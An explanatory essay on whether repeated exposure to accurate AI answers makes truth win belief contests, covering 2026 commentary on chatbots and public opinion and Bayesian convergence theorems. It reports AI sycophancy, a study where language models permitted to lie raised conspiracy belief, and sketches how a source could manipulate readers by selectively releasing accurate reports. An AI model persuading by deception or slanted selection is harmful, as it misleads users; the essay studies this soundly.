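# Do long-run exposure arguments guarantee that truthful AI wins belief contests?

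## The claim that truth wins with enough exposure

A long-run exposure argument is the claim that enough contact with accurate information brings people to the truth, whatever they believed at first. Political writers have used versions of it for centuries to defend free speech, and statisticians have proved theorems that resemble it mathematically. Since chatbots became an ordinary way to look things up, people have applied it to artificial intelligence. If AI systems mostly give accurate answers and people keep asking them questions, opinion should move towards the facts, and misleading AI should lose in the end.

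The prediction matters most for belief contests, in which two or more sources try to move the same people towards different answers to one question. One source might be a truthful AI, meaning a system that states only what is accurate, though it may still give a lopsided selection of accurate statements. Its rival might be a propagandist's chatbot, or a chatbot that flatters its users.

### What people claimed in 2026

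Early in 2026, Dylan Matthews's *Pro-social media* sorted communication technologies by whether they make people's views of reality diverge or converge. Matthews argues that the printing press and social media make them diverge by giving people access to more, and more varied, stories about the world, while American network television made them converge. In the mid-1960s, 90 per cent of the televisions in use at the dinner hour showed one of three newscasts. Matthews groups large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, with television. Their makers train them on much the same text, and they behave in much the same way for everyone until a user supplies some context.

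The essay's example is a quarrel on X about Renee Good, whom an immigration agent shot dead in Minneapolis. Users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, whether Good had been trying to run the agent over. Grok's answer was no, which many people reading the exchange did not want to hear. Matthews calls the general idea a "provisional theory" and worries most about sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with the user.

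The philosopher Dan Williams built on this in *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, an essay of 3 March 2026. He argues that social media moved influence from experts to the masses, while language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion". Roper (2026) quotes that line with approval in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* Williams calls this effect "technocratising". He reasons that a company trying to sell expert-level intelligence to everyone has little to gain from a partisan or misinformed product, and runs legal and reputational risks when its systems produce dangerous falsehoods. According to a report on the essay by the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, he also thinks language models can persuade people where human experts fail, because they answer each person's own odd questions, do not tire, and lack the condescension that people resent in experts.

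Williams hedged these claims heavily, calling the thesis "highly speculative". Hvylya reports that its strongest support is Williams's own extensive use of language models. Williams also acknowledged that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong", and Hvylya reports the concern that a technology that spreads it might reduce the diversity of views in society. Williams expects an effect only "at the margin", since most people pay little attention to politics, and thinks that bringing immigration policy closer to what voters want would do more to counter right-wing populism than any change in the information environment.

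Later that month, John Burn-Murdoch tried to quantify the idea in a Financial Times article, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*. Each chatbot held several conversations with simulated users on each of 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. Half of these users had no political background, and half had personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Burn-Murdoch matched users to chatbots using YouGov data on which partisans prefer which platform, Hvylya reports.

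Every chatbot nudged users away from the extremes. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. On average this held even when the chatbot knew the user's leanings. Burn-Murdoch also found that the chatbots almost never agreed with conspiracy beliefs, such as a link between vaccines and autism. These beliefs are more common among people who post on social media than in the general population.

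Less of this concerns people than it seems. The simulated users were language models, as James Rosen-Birch objected in UnHerd (2026), and Burn-Murdoch did not measure how far anyone's opinion moved. On Rosen-Birch's account, the test averaged the user's initial position and the chatbot's position, weighting the user's at 80 per cent and the chatbot's at 20 per cent. Burn-Murdoch justified the weighting by citing a study in *Science* of chatbots instructed to persuade, which is different from answering questions.

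If each conversation moves a user's opinion 20% of the way to the chatbot's, then on a scale from 0 to 10, a user at 10 who talks to a chatbot at 6 ends at 9.2 after one conversation and about 6.4 after ten. The same rule would move a moderate at 5 outwards to 5.8 after one conversation with a chatbot at 9. Repeated exposure would therefore bring users to the chatbot's position, whether or not that position is true. Regular users of different chatbots would also settle in different places, with Grok's users to the right of GPT's.

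The test did usefully measure where chatbots' answers lie. Burn-Murdoch reads the result as a pull "towards objective reality". From Arse to Elbow's *Will AI Revive the Centre?* (2026) replies that the middle of opinion is conventional wisdom, and that some of today's fringe opinions may prove right. The blog also questions the scale, because the survey data seem to accentuate party differences, so that the "far left" position was roughly Barack Obama's. The finding about vaccines and rigged elections withstands this criticism best, because those answers can be compared with facts and not just with a midpoint.

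By November the thesis had become a short argument. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, subtitled "Definitely maybe", reasons that chatbots have become a common source of information (42 per cent of American adults use them to search for it, in a Pew survey), that social media rewards engagement over accuracy, and that AI companies build first for lawyers, bankers and other professionals who need accurate answers. Kotran concludes that everyone else then benefits.

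None of these writers quite asserts that truth must eventually win, but the psychologist Tom Stafford comes close in *Language models are persuasive*. The December 2025 essay discusses two large experiments in which the persuasiveness of AI depended mostly on how much evidence and argument it supplied. Stafford concludes that persuasion against the facts may work "temporarily", but that the advantage lies with whoever's case best fits the truth, and that people will learn to distrust models that push out lies. But Stafford also reports that in one of the experiments the more persuasive models were less accurate, and that inaccuracy was not associated with any loss of persuasive effect. The penalty for lying therefore has to come later, from a loss of trust that the experiment did not observe.

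### Milton, Mill and the asymmetric weapon

John Milton gave the idea its most famous form in *Areopagitica* (1644), a pamphlet against the licensing of books. Milton wrote that Truth and Falsehood should be left to grapple, because nobody had ever known Truth to lose "in a free and open encounter". John Stuart Mill, who often gets credit for the same view, was more doubtful in *On Liberty* (1859). Mill called the claim that truth always triumphs over persecution one of the "pleasant falsehoods". The real advantage of a true opinion, in Mill's view, is that people tend to rediscover it over the ages. Persecutors may extinguish it many times before one of the rediscoveries comes in a more favorable period.

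Scott Alexander's essay *Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons* supplied the modern terms "symmetric" and "asymmetric" weapons, and LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* reproduces the main passage. A symmetric weapon works equally well for both sides. Violence and rhetoric are examples, and rhetoric served both Martin Luther King and Hitler. Logical debate is asymmetric, because when people do it properly it can prove only true things, so the side that is right can bring stronger evidence and cite more experts. Alexander says this advantage appears where "everyone is charitable and intelligent and wise", and that such conditions "may or may not ever happen in real life". Davis Kingsley later added that some weapons are asymmetric in favour of the wrong side.

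An AI persuader does not fit neatly into either class. It uses evidence and argument, which should make it asymmetric, but it can also invent the evidence, and readers usually can't quickly tell when it has done so.

### Four claims that are easy to confuse

"Truth wins with enough exposure" can mean any of the following:

1. One person who keeps receiving evidence learns the truth.
2. Two people who keep receiving the same evidence come to agree.
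3. A truthful source beats a misleading one when both address the same people.
4. A whole society comes to believe the truth.

Agreement is easy to mistake for truth. Matthews's essay distinguishes them, saying that the three television networks brought Americans together around "an inherently limited and slanted consensus". In 1961 the head of CBS, William Paley, fired the reporter Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, who were challenging segregation in the South. Viewers could come to agree about civil rights by watching the same cautious newscast without learning anything about the subject. Burn-Murdoch's result, if it carried over to people, would also be about agreement rather than truth. Mathematicians routinely distinguish the two. The best-known theorem in this area, which David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, is about two observers' forecasts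 converging.

A person who has learned the truth from a steady flow of evidence can still lose it in a belief contest. In the simplest models of learning, the evidence comes from nature, but in a contest at least one source chooses its words for their effect. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans, each of whom discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. When the instructions allowed lying, the experiments gave no consistent evidence that truth had the advantage. The models could substantially raise or lower belief in the conspiracy. These were single conversations rather than long-run exposure, and subsequent corrections did reverse the increase in belief. Still, a supporter of the long-run argument cannot assume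 that truth starts with an advantage that grows over time.

Across a whole society, a truthful source may enter few belief contests, even if it wins every one it enters. Kotran limits the conclusion to people who turn to chatbots "instead of scrolling a feed". Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, sees no evidence yet that AI's persuasiveness in studies carries over to the outside world.

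### The argument as premises

For the conclusion to follow, the long-run exposure argument needs five premises about the people concerned and the evidence they meet.

1. Overlapping starting beliefs: everyone gives the true answer at least some chance at the outset.
2. Agreement on what evidence means: everyone takes a given piece of evidence to favour the answer that it really does favour, and by about the right amount.
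3. Unfiltered evidence: what reaches people is what an impartial source would pass on, and nobody has picked it for the side it supports.
4. Actual exposure: people do keep meeting this evidence, including the people who would rather not.
5. Enough time: the evidence adds up before the belief has had its consequences, such as a vote or a refused vaccine.

These premises imply that each person comes to believe the truth, so people agree and the misleading source loses. If one premise fails, the truth may still win, but the argument gives no reason to expect it.

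The writers above support these premises unevenly. Williams points out that language models have corrected conspiracy beliefs that many had assumed were "beyond the reach of rational persuasion", which bears on the premise about starting beliefs. Alexander's debaters, who are charitable, intelligent and wise, agree on what evidence means. Kotran's usage figures concern exposure. Stafford's word "temporarily" concerns time but doesn't specify how long.

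Unfiltered evidence gets the most attention, through the commercial case for accurate AI, and also the most opposition. Roper objects that the models belong to a few companies with no interest in "speaking truth to power", and points to Google's rewriting of publishers' headlines in its search results without their permission. A rewritten headline can change what a reader takes from the story without being false. The commercial argument is strongest against outright falsehood, which embarrasses a company and may get it sued. It is much weaker against selection, where every sentence is accurate but the choice of sentences is slanted.

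### Bayes' rule and the drift of belief

To see what each premise contributes, it helps to have a reader simple enough to calculate. A Bayesian agent is an idealised reasoner who holds a probability for each possible answer and revises it by Bayes' rule. The probability before some piece of evidence is the prior, and the probability afterwards is the posterior. For a claim H and a report E, the rule is

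P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E),

where P(E) is the overall probability of getting that report, averaged over H being true and H being false.

Suppose H is the claim that a certain drug lowers blood pressure, and each report gives the result of one small trial. A report favours H with probability 0.6 if H is true and 0.4 if H is false. The reports are independent, and each accurately states what its trial found. Some will still support the wrong conclusion, because small trials can go wrong by chance.

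A reader with a prior of 50 per cent who sees a favourable report has a posterior of 0.6 × 0.5 divided by (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5), which is 60 per cent. A more sceptical reader, with a prior of 10 per cent, sees the same report and moves to only 14.3 per cent. The report multiplies both readers' odds by 1.5, and their responses look different only because they are expressed as percentages.

The effect of a report is clearer in terms of odds, which are the probability of H divided by the probability that it is false. Bayes' rule then becomes a single multiplication. A favourable report multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 0.4/0.6. After a favourable report, the first reader goes from odds of 1 to 1.5, and the sceptic from 1/9 to 1/6. Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. On this log-odds scale, even odds are zero, positive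 numbers favour H, and independent pieces of evidence add up. One report moves either reader by 0.405, the logarithm of 1.5, upwards if it favours H and downwards if it does not.

The average movement per report is the drift. If H is true, 60 per cent of reports push up and 40 per cent push down, so the drift is

0.6 × 0.405 − 0.4 × 0.405 = 0.081.

The average drift per report is small compared with the individual steps, so after ten reports a reader may well have moved away from H. But the chance movements tend to cancel out while the drift accumulates, and after a hundred reports fewer than 2 readers in 100 will have seen more reports against H than for it. The table follows two readers for whom exactly 60 per cent of reports favour H.

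| Reports read | Reader who starts at 50% | Reader who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 10 | 69% | 20% |
| 50 | 98.3% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 99.7% |

The long-run exposure argument holds in this case. Both readers learn the truth and so come to agree, although the gap between them on the log-odds scale is still 2.2 after a hundred reports, as it was at the start. Their priors still contribute that gap, but so much evidence has accumulated that the priors hardly matter.

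Each of the five premises corresponds to something in this calculation. The starting belief is the reader's initial position on the scale. A reader who gives H a probability of exactly zero starts infinitely far down, and no number of steps of 0.405 will change that. Agreement on what evidence means fixes the size and direction of each step, so a reader who thinks favourable trials are the work of a corrupt industry may move down the scale in response to trials that move others up. Exposure and time determine the number of steps.

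Selection changes the drift itself, because the drift depends on the share of favourable reports among those that reach the reader, which can differ from their share among all reports. Suppose the reader takes the reports for a fair sample. With 60 favourable reports in every hundred, the drift is 0.081. With 50 it is zero, and the reader's belief wanders without settling on either answer. With 40 it is −0.081, and the reader grows sure that H is false at the same average rate at which the readers in the table learned that it is true. A source can produce this result without one inaccurate report by holding back enough of the favourable trials.

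## What the convergence theorems prove

Both readers of the drug trials came to believe the truth, and so came to agree. Three theorems generalize parts of that result. Leonard Savage's theorem covers one agent choosing among a few possible answers, and Joseph Doob's covers one agent choosing among infinitely many. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins's theorem covers two agents who forecast the same data, and its conclusion is that they will agree. People often summarize all three as "Bayesians converge to the truth", but that describes only Savage's and Doob's results.

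### Savage: a few answers and many signals

In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), Savage showed that a person who makes enough observations is almost certain to become almost sure of the true answer to a question. This holds if there are finitely many possible answers and the person starts by giving each a positive probability. The observations must also be independent and follow a fixed distribution whichever answer is true, with a different distribution for each answer.

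The proof generalises the drift calculation to the true answer and any false one. Each observation has a likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the true answer divided by its probability under the false one, and the logarithm of this ratio is added to the log-odds between the two answers. In the drug example, each addition was either 0.405 or −0.405, and the average was 0.081. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent additions settles near its expected value, so after n reports the log-odds are roughly the starting value plus 0.081n. A reader who starts at odds of a million to one against H, or log-odds of −13.8, needs about 170 reports to reach even odds.

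The drift always favours the truth, for a reason that comes up again in Blackwell and Dubins's proof. Suppose H is true. A favourable report multiplies the odds against H by 2/3 and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 3/2, so the average multiplier is 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3/2 = 1, and the average odds against H stay constant. The odds still shrink towards zero for almost every reader. The average stays constant because a few readers, who happened to see long runs of misleading trials, have enormous odds against H. Taking logarithms gives those readers much less weight, and the average step is then −0.081. For any two answers that imply different distributions, the average multiplier is at most 1 and the average logarithm of the multiplier is negative.

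Identification is the condition that different answers would produce different long-run data. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, gives an example in which it fails. Someone hears the results of a long series of coin tosses and has to work out whether the coin favours heads or tails by two to one, and whether it is a nickel, a dime or a quarter. They will eventually learn the bias from the tosses, but never the denomination.

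Savage's guarantee is stronger than the two that follow in one respect, because its probability of success is calculated under the true answer, whatever the person believes about that answer. But the guarantee holds only if the person's list of possible answers includes the true one and the observations arise in the way the person supposes.

### Doob: infinitely many answers

A coin's bias can be any number between 0 and 1. An agent whose prior is spread smoothly over that range gives every exact value a probability of zero, including the true one, so Savage's theorem does not apply. Learning the truth here means that the posterior concentrates in smaller and smaller intervals around the true value. Doob proved in 1949 that, given identification, this happens for every value of the unknown quantity except possibly a set to which the agent's own prior gives probability zero.

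That exception can cover a great deal. In Belot's extreme case, an agent starts out certain that a coin lands heads one time in three. The agent's posterior is right if the bias is one-third and wrong forever if it is anything else. Doob's theorem still holds, because the agent gave all those other values probability zero, so they fall within the exception.

As Belot recounts, David Freedman showed in 1963 that an open-minded agent will learn the true chances when each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, as with a coin or a die. Open-minded here means that the agent's prior gives some positive probability to every neighbourhood of the true chances, however small. This is not enough when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about the chances, there is a prior that is open to the first in this sense but will lead an agent to near-certainty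 that the second is true, even when the data come from the first.

### Blackwell and Dubins: two forecasts of one future

Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 theorem is about forecasts of data, while Savage's and Doob's are about hypotheses. Two agents watch the same endless sequence of observations. Before it starts, one has a probability distribution P over the possible infinite sequences, and the other has a distribution Q. After n observations, each agent conditions on them to get a new forecast of the entire remaining sequence.

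Two definitions make the result exact. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P if every event that has probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. In other words, the P-agent has not ruled out anything that the Q-agent considers possible. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical, and 1 if one of them treats as certain something that the other treats as impossible. (Some authors double it, so that it runs from 0 to 2.)

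The theorem is that if Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then the total variation distance between the two agents' conditional forecasts of the whole future tends to zero as n grows, with probability one according to Q.

The guarantee holds only "according to Q", so the P-agent may not be certain of agreement even when the Q-agent is. Suppose the Q-agent is sure that a coin is fair, while the P-agent thinks it equally likely that the coin is fair or that it lands heads nine times in ten. The P-agent has ruled out nothing that the Q-agent thinks possible, so the Q-agent can be certain that the two will come to agree. The P-agent cannot, because it sees a 50 per cent chance that the coin is biased, in which case the Q-agent will go on calling it fair forever. Both agents can be certain of agreement only if absolute continuity holds in both directions, as QuantEcon's lecture *Merging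 of Opinions* explains.

### Why the forecasts merge

The proof follows one number, the likelihood ratio. After n observations it is

Z(n) = Q(the record so far) / P(the record so far),

and it measures how much better the Q-agent has done than the P-agent at forecasting what actually happened. It starts at 1.

From the P-agent's point of view, the likelihood ratio is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value, such as a gambler's wealth in a series of fair bets. To see why, suppose the next observation will be one of several outcomes x. Outcome x multiplies the ratio by Q(x)/P(x), where both probabilities are conditional on the record so far. The P-agent expects x with probability P(x), so the average multiplier is the sum of P(x) × Q(x)/P(x), which is the sum of the Q(x), or 1. The odds against H in the drug example stayed level on average for the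 same reason.

Doob also proved that a nonnegative martingale converges, with probability one, to a finite limit. The likelihood ratio therefore has a finite limit, Z. Absolute continuity ensures that Z fully describes how Q compares with P over infinite sequences, and that Z is nonzero with probability one under Q.

The distance between the two forecasts then has a formula:

distance after n observations = (the P-agent's expected value of |Z − Z(n)|, given the record) / (2 × Z(n)).

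The numerator is how much further the P-agent expects the ratio to move. It shrinks to zero as the ratio settles, but proving this takes care because a tiny chance of an enormous late jump could keep the expectation from shrinking. The denominator approaches a positive number, so the fraction goes to zero, and the distance does too.

Less formally, the likelihood ratio changes whenever the two agents assign different probabilities to what happens next. If it has permanently stopped changing, their forecasts must be close. Without absolute continuity, the ratio can keep falling towards zero or rising without limit while the agents' forecasts get no closer together.

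### Two opinions about a coin

Suppose one agent has a uniform prior over a coin's bias, so that every value from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. The other has a prior called Beta(18, 2), which amounts to having already seen 18 heads and 2 tails in a block of earlier tosses and counting them along with the new ones. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1) in the same notation. An agent with a Beta(a, b) prior who has seen k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of

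(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Before any tosses, the two agents' forecasts of heads are 0.50 and 0.90. After 6 heads in 10 tosses, they are 7/12 and 24/30. The table shows how the forecasts change with more tosses if the share of heads stays at 60 per cent. The likelihood ratio in the last column is the probability the first agent gave to the whole record of tosses, divided by the probability the second agent gave to it.

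| Tosses | Heads | Forecast for next toss, uniform prior | Forecast for next toss, Beta(18, 2) prior | Total variation distance, whole future | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 24 |
| 1,000 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.606 | 0.16 | 40 |

After a thousand tosses, the agents differ by less than one percentage point about the next toss, but by 16 points about whether the share of heads in all future tosses, taken to infinity, will be above 60.3 per cent. The agent with the uniform prior gives this about 42 per cent, and the other agent about 58 per cent. Total variation is the largest difference between two forecasts on any event, including events that depend on infinitely many tosses, so it can be large even when the agents nearly agree about the next toss.

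The likelihood ratio approaches about 43, the ratio of the two prior densities at a bias of 0.6. The first agent has therefore forecast the record far better than the second, and that difference will remain as more data arrive. But the second agent will forecast almost as well from now on, because merging brings the two agents' future forecasts together.

In this example, the theorem does not apply if the coin's bias is exactly 0.6, because both agents gave that exact value a probability of zero. For this case, QuantEcon cites the Bernstein–von Mises theorem. As data accumulate, both posteriors come to resemble the same narrow bell curve around the observed share of heads.

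### What merging leaves open

The theorem holds even if the agents' priors differ widely, for example by forecasting heads at 0.50 and 0.90, as long as neither agent has ruled out what the other considers possible. This made the result attractive to Savage's followers, who held that rationality does not single out one correct prior and had to answer the complaint that Bayesian opinions are therefore merely subjective. Robert Aumann's 1976 agreement theorem covers the opposite case, in which agents share a prior but have different private information. If they have common knowledge of each other's probabilities for an event, those probabilities must be equal.

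Whether the shared forecast is true of the world depends on what Q stands for, and Pomatto, Al-Najjar and Sandroni (2014), in *Merging and Testing Opinions*, distinguish two interpretations. If Q is a second person's opinion, the theorem implies that the two people will reach consensus. If Q is the process that generates the data, it implies that the P-agent's forecasts will become accurate. Savage's agent always meets the theorem's condition under the second interpretation. For example, a sceptic who gives the true answer a 10 per cent prior gives every event at least a tenth of its true probability, and so doesn't give zero to any event that has a positive chance of happening. Two people with more elaborate priors can meet the condition with respect to each other but fail it with respect to the world.

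People can forecast the data accurately and still hold false beliefs about the subject. In the drug example, a source holds back favourable trials, so the misled readers see only 40 favourable reports in every hundred and grow sure that H is false. The forecasts of any two such readers merge. Both expect 40 per cent of future reports to be favourable, and they are right about that but wrong about the drug. Agents can also agree about all future reports and still disagree about the underlying fact.

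The theorem has no deadline for agreement either, and disagreement can grow along the way. QuantEcon constructs a case with five possible outcomes. One agent thinks them equally likely, and the other gives them probabilities of 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4, so the distance between their forecasts is 0.2. They then learn whether the outcome is among the first two or the last three. Beforehand, the first agent expects this news to increase the distance to 0.30 on average, and the second expects an average of 0.23. The next observation reveals the outcome and ends the disagreement. Vovk (2024), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, knows of no result about forecasts of the whole future that covers a finite number of observations.

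Finally, the theorem assumes that both agents condition on the same complete record and are certain of what is in it. Vovk drops the certainty assumption and finds that merging then fails unless something else brings the forecasters together. The shared-record assumption fits an audience watching one newscast better than it fits people talking to chatbots. Once users supply their own context, they get different replies and each has a private record. The theorem does not cover two people who have read different things.

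### Forecasting only the near future

Merging over the whole future is a demanding standard, and by that standard the two coin-watchers never learn the truth. Suppose the bias is exactly 0.6. A forecaster who knows this is certain that the long-run share of heads will be 0.6. Each agent has spread belief smoothly over all possible biases, so each gives that exact value a probability of zero, however many tosses they have seen. The total variation distance between either agent's forecast and the true one therefore stays at 1, the maximum. The agents' forecasts merge with each other but not with the true one, even though, with enough tosses, each agent can estimate the probability of the next head to any desired precision.

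In 1994 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proposed a milder standard, weak merging, in *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*. Two forecasts merge weakly if their probabilities converge for the next observation, or for any fixed number of observations ahead, such as the next ten. The coin-watchers' forecasts merge weakly with each other and with the truth. Kalai and Lehrer were studying repeated games, in which a player mostly needs to predict an opponent's next few moves.

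Weak merging also needs weaker assumptions. In *Compatible Measures and Merging*, Lehrer and Smorodinsky relax the standard further by allowing occasional lapses, provided their share of the time shrinks to zero. They show that forecasts can meet this looser standard in many cases where absolute continuity fails. For instance, it is enough for the agent's prior to be suitably spread around the true process, as the coin-watchers' priors are spread around 0.6. But Pomatto and colleagues show that absolute continuity is essentially necessary, as well as sufficient, for merging over the whole future.

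A supporter of the long-run exposure argument can reasonably settle for weak merging, because someone deciding whether to take the drug needs good forecasts of the next few months, not of an infinite sequence. But settling for weak merging doesn't help the readers of filtered reports, who already forecast the next report perfectly.

### "With probability one", according to whom?

Savage's theorem uses the probabilities that hold given the true answer, while Doob's and Blackwell and Dubins's use an agent's own probabilities. Doob's agent is certain in advance that it will learn the truth, and Blackwell and Dubins's Q-agent is certain in advance that it will come to agree with the P-agent. Neither agent's certainty guarantees that it will be right.

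John Earman raised this doubt in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992), and Clark Glymour, Colin Howson and Kevin Kelly have raised it too. As Belot summarises their point, the theorems establish that Bayesian agents think there is no chance of their own opinions failing to converge to the truth. The theorems do not establish that those opinions will converge. The agent who was certain of a one-third bias shows that such confidence can be misplaced.

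Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* quotes a defence that Brian Skyrms offered in 1984. Skyrms argued that an agent is mistaken to ask why the real situation should not lie in the set with probability zero, because that probability is the agent's own degree of belief: "You do believe that the real situation is not in that ...". Zaffora Blando concludes from this only that someone committed to probabilistic coherence cannot also be a sceptic about learning from experience. The theorems give such a person no reason, beyond what was already in their prior, to think that the learning will succeed.

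Vovk's version of the merging theorem does not need this clause because it replaces probability with betting. Two forecasters each quote odds, and a third player, whom Vovk calls Sceptic, starts with one unit of play money against each and bets at those odds without going into debt. Sceptic discredits a forecaster if the capital held against that forecaster grows without limit. Vovk proves that Sceptic has a strategy under which, for every sequence of observations, either the two forecasts converge in total variation or Sceptic discredits at least one forecaster.

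The strategy exploits any disagreement. Suppose one forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.5. Sceptic's bet against the first multiplies the capital on that side by 0.833 on heads and 1.667 on tails, which is fair at the first forecaster's odds. The bet against the second multiplies its capital by 1.333 on heads and 0.667 on tails, which is fair at the second's odds. The product of the two capitals therefore grows by 11 per cent on either outcome, since 0.833 × 1.333 and 1.667 × 0.667 both equal about 1.11. After fifty such tosses, the product is about 194 times its starting value, so Sceptic has multiplied the stake against at least one of the forecasters by 13 or more.

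Vovk takes the theorem to connect two philosophical accounts of truth, as agreement with reality and as the point on which opinions converge. Forecasters who keep passing tests against reality must come to agree with one another. But agreement doesn't show that forecasters are right, since two who copy each other agree from the start and may both be wrong. Sceptic also tests forecasts only against the observations that arrive, so two forecasters who read the same filtered reports would pass every test.

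### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot went further than Earman, arguing that the theorems count against Bayesianism as an account of rationality because they rule out a kind of modesty that a reasonable person might well have.

The argument uses questions far harder to settle than a coin's bias. An agent sees an endless string of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole string is periodic, meaning that it repeats a fixed pattern forever. Any finite stretch of digits is compatible with either answer. Belot calls an agent open-minded about the question if, after any run of digits, some continuation would bring the agent's probability for "periodic" to one-half or more and another would bring it below one-half, so that no finite record commits the agent for good.

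A string that defeats such an agent is easy to construct. It starts with digits that push the probability above one-half, followed by a block that pushes it below, then another that pushes it back above, and so on without end. The next block always exists because the agent is open-minded. The agent therefore changes sides infinitely often and never settles on the truth.

Belot then argues that these strings are typical in a topological sense, which a game can illustrate. Two players take turns extending a string, each adding a block of any length. A set of strings is topologically small, or "meagre", if the second player can always keep the finished string out of it. If the agent is open-minded, the second player can add a block on every turn that sends the agent's probability above one-half and then back below it. The strings on which the agent eventually stops changing sides therefore form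 a meagre set, so failure is typical. The agent still must give failure a probability of zero, as in the easy case of the coin. Belot concludes that Bayesians "are forbidden to think that there is any chance" of being fooled in the long run.

One reply, from Jessi Cisewski, Joseph Kadane and colleagues in 2018, is that nobody should have to treat topologically small sets as improbable. Anyone who expects a fair coin to land heads about half the time in the long run already treats such a set as probable. The sequences of flips with that long-run frequency form a meagre (topologically small) set, yet by the law of large numbers a fair coin produces one of them with probability one.

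Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, accept that point but deny that it answers Belot. On their reading, Belot needs to show only that a rational person may doubt their own success on such problems, not that everyone must, and standard Bayesianism prohibits that doubt.

Adam Elga's 2016 reply, which Nielsen and Stewart defend and extend, shows that an agent can give a positive probability to failing on one of Belot's problems if it drops countable additivity. The convergence theorems rely on this rule, which says that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bruno de Finetti had long objected to the rule because it prohibits a fair lottery over all the whole numbers. If every ticket has the same positive probability, the sum is infinite, and if every ticket has probability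 zero, the sum is zero. Without the rule, the probability that some ticket wins can be one even though each ticket has probability zero.

Blackwell and Dubins's merging theorem assumes countable additivity. Pomatto and colleagues show that without it, two agents can start with compatible opinions, see the same data forever and never agree. Savage's axioms do not include countable additivity, so an agent can be fully rational by his standards and still fall outside the theorem. Dropping countable additivity also makes it harder to discredit ignorant experts. If experts may announce any opinion that Savage's axioms allow, then for every test that an informed and honest expert would probably pass, an ignorant expert has a way of choosing forecasts at random that will probably pass too.

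Brian Weatherson proposed in 2015 that a modest agent should hold imprecise probabilities. In the same year Simon Huttegger argued, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, that most of the worry goes away once convergence is about an arbitrarily large but finite number of observations. Nobody sees an infinite string of observations, and a question that only an infinite string could answer is an odd test of a way of learning. Belot's 2013 paper does imagine a case in which such a question arises naturally. Someone studies a physical system that is probably chaotic but may be periodic, and tries to tell which from an endless record of its behaviour. Belot uses this case against a different reply, that rationality might forbid open-minded priors on these problems.

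Zaffora Blando instead asks which questions the objection applies to. Bayesian learning succeeds both with probability one and on topologically typical data for several natural classes of question, those in which a long enough record nearly determines the answer. Every sufficiently complex class contains some questions on which it fails on typical data.

Savage's theorem applies to the drug trials, which offer two answers, but it assumes that chance produces the reports, with a fixed 60 or 40 per cent favouring H. A source that could see a reader's current belief, and had enough true reports of both kinds, could do to this reader what Belot's string does to the open-minded agent. It would release favourable trials until the reader believed H, then unfavourable ones until the reader stopped believing it, and so on for as long as the reader kept reading.

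## Checking whether starting beliefs overlap enough

The first premise of the long-run exposure argument, that starting beliefs overlap, is harder to meet than it sounds. Beliefs overlap if neither person has ruled out what the other thinks possible. The Blackwell–Dubins theorem requires this for every event in the endless sequence of evidence, a condition called absolute continuity. People who seem perfectly open-minded can fail it, even though few say they are absolutely certain about a drug or a vaccine. *Change My View?* (2026), a study of persuasion in online debate, makes the condition sound easier to meet by describing the theorem as a result about agents with "non-dogmatic prior beliefs".

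### Overlap across whole histories

Suppose Ann and Ben read the same reports of drug trials. Both think the reports are independent, but Ann is certain that each has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the drug, and Ben is certain of 50 per cent. Both give every finite record a positive probability, even a hundred favourable reports in a row. Yet Ann is certain that the long-run share of favourable reports will be 60 per cent, and Ben gives that a probability of zero. However many reports they read, Ann will keep forecasting a 60 per cent chance that the next one favours the drug, and Ben a 50 per cent chance.

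Ann and Ben satisfy what Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* calls local absolute continuity, which concerns only events that a finite amount of evidence can settle. They fail full absolute continuity in the most extreme way, because one is certain of something to which the other assigns probability zero. Mathematicians call such priors mutually singular.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, explain why the condition is stricter than it looks. When there are finitely many outcomes, anyone can give each a positive probability, so only a dogmatist fails the condition. But nobody can give every infinite sequence a positive probability, because there are uncountably many. Ben's prior makes all records of the same length equally likely. Over infinite sequences, this amounts to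 certainty about the long-run share, even though it looks open-minded.

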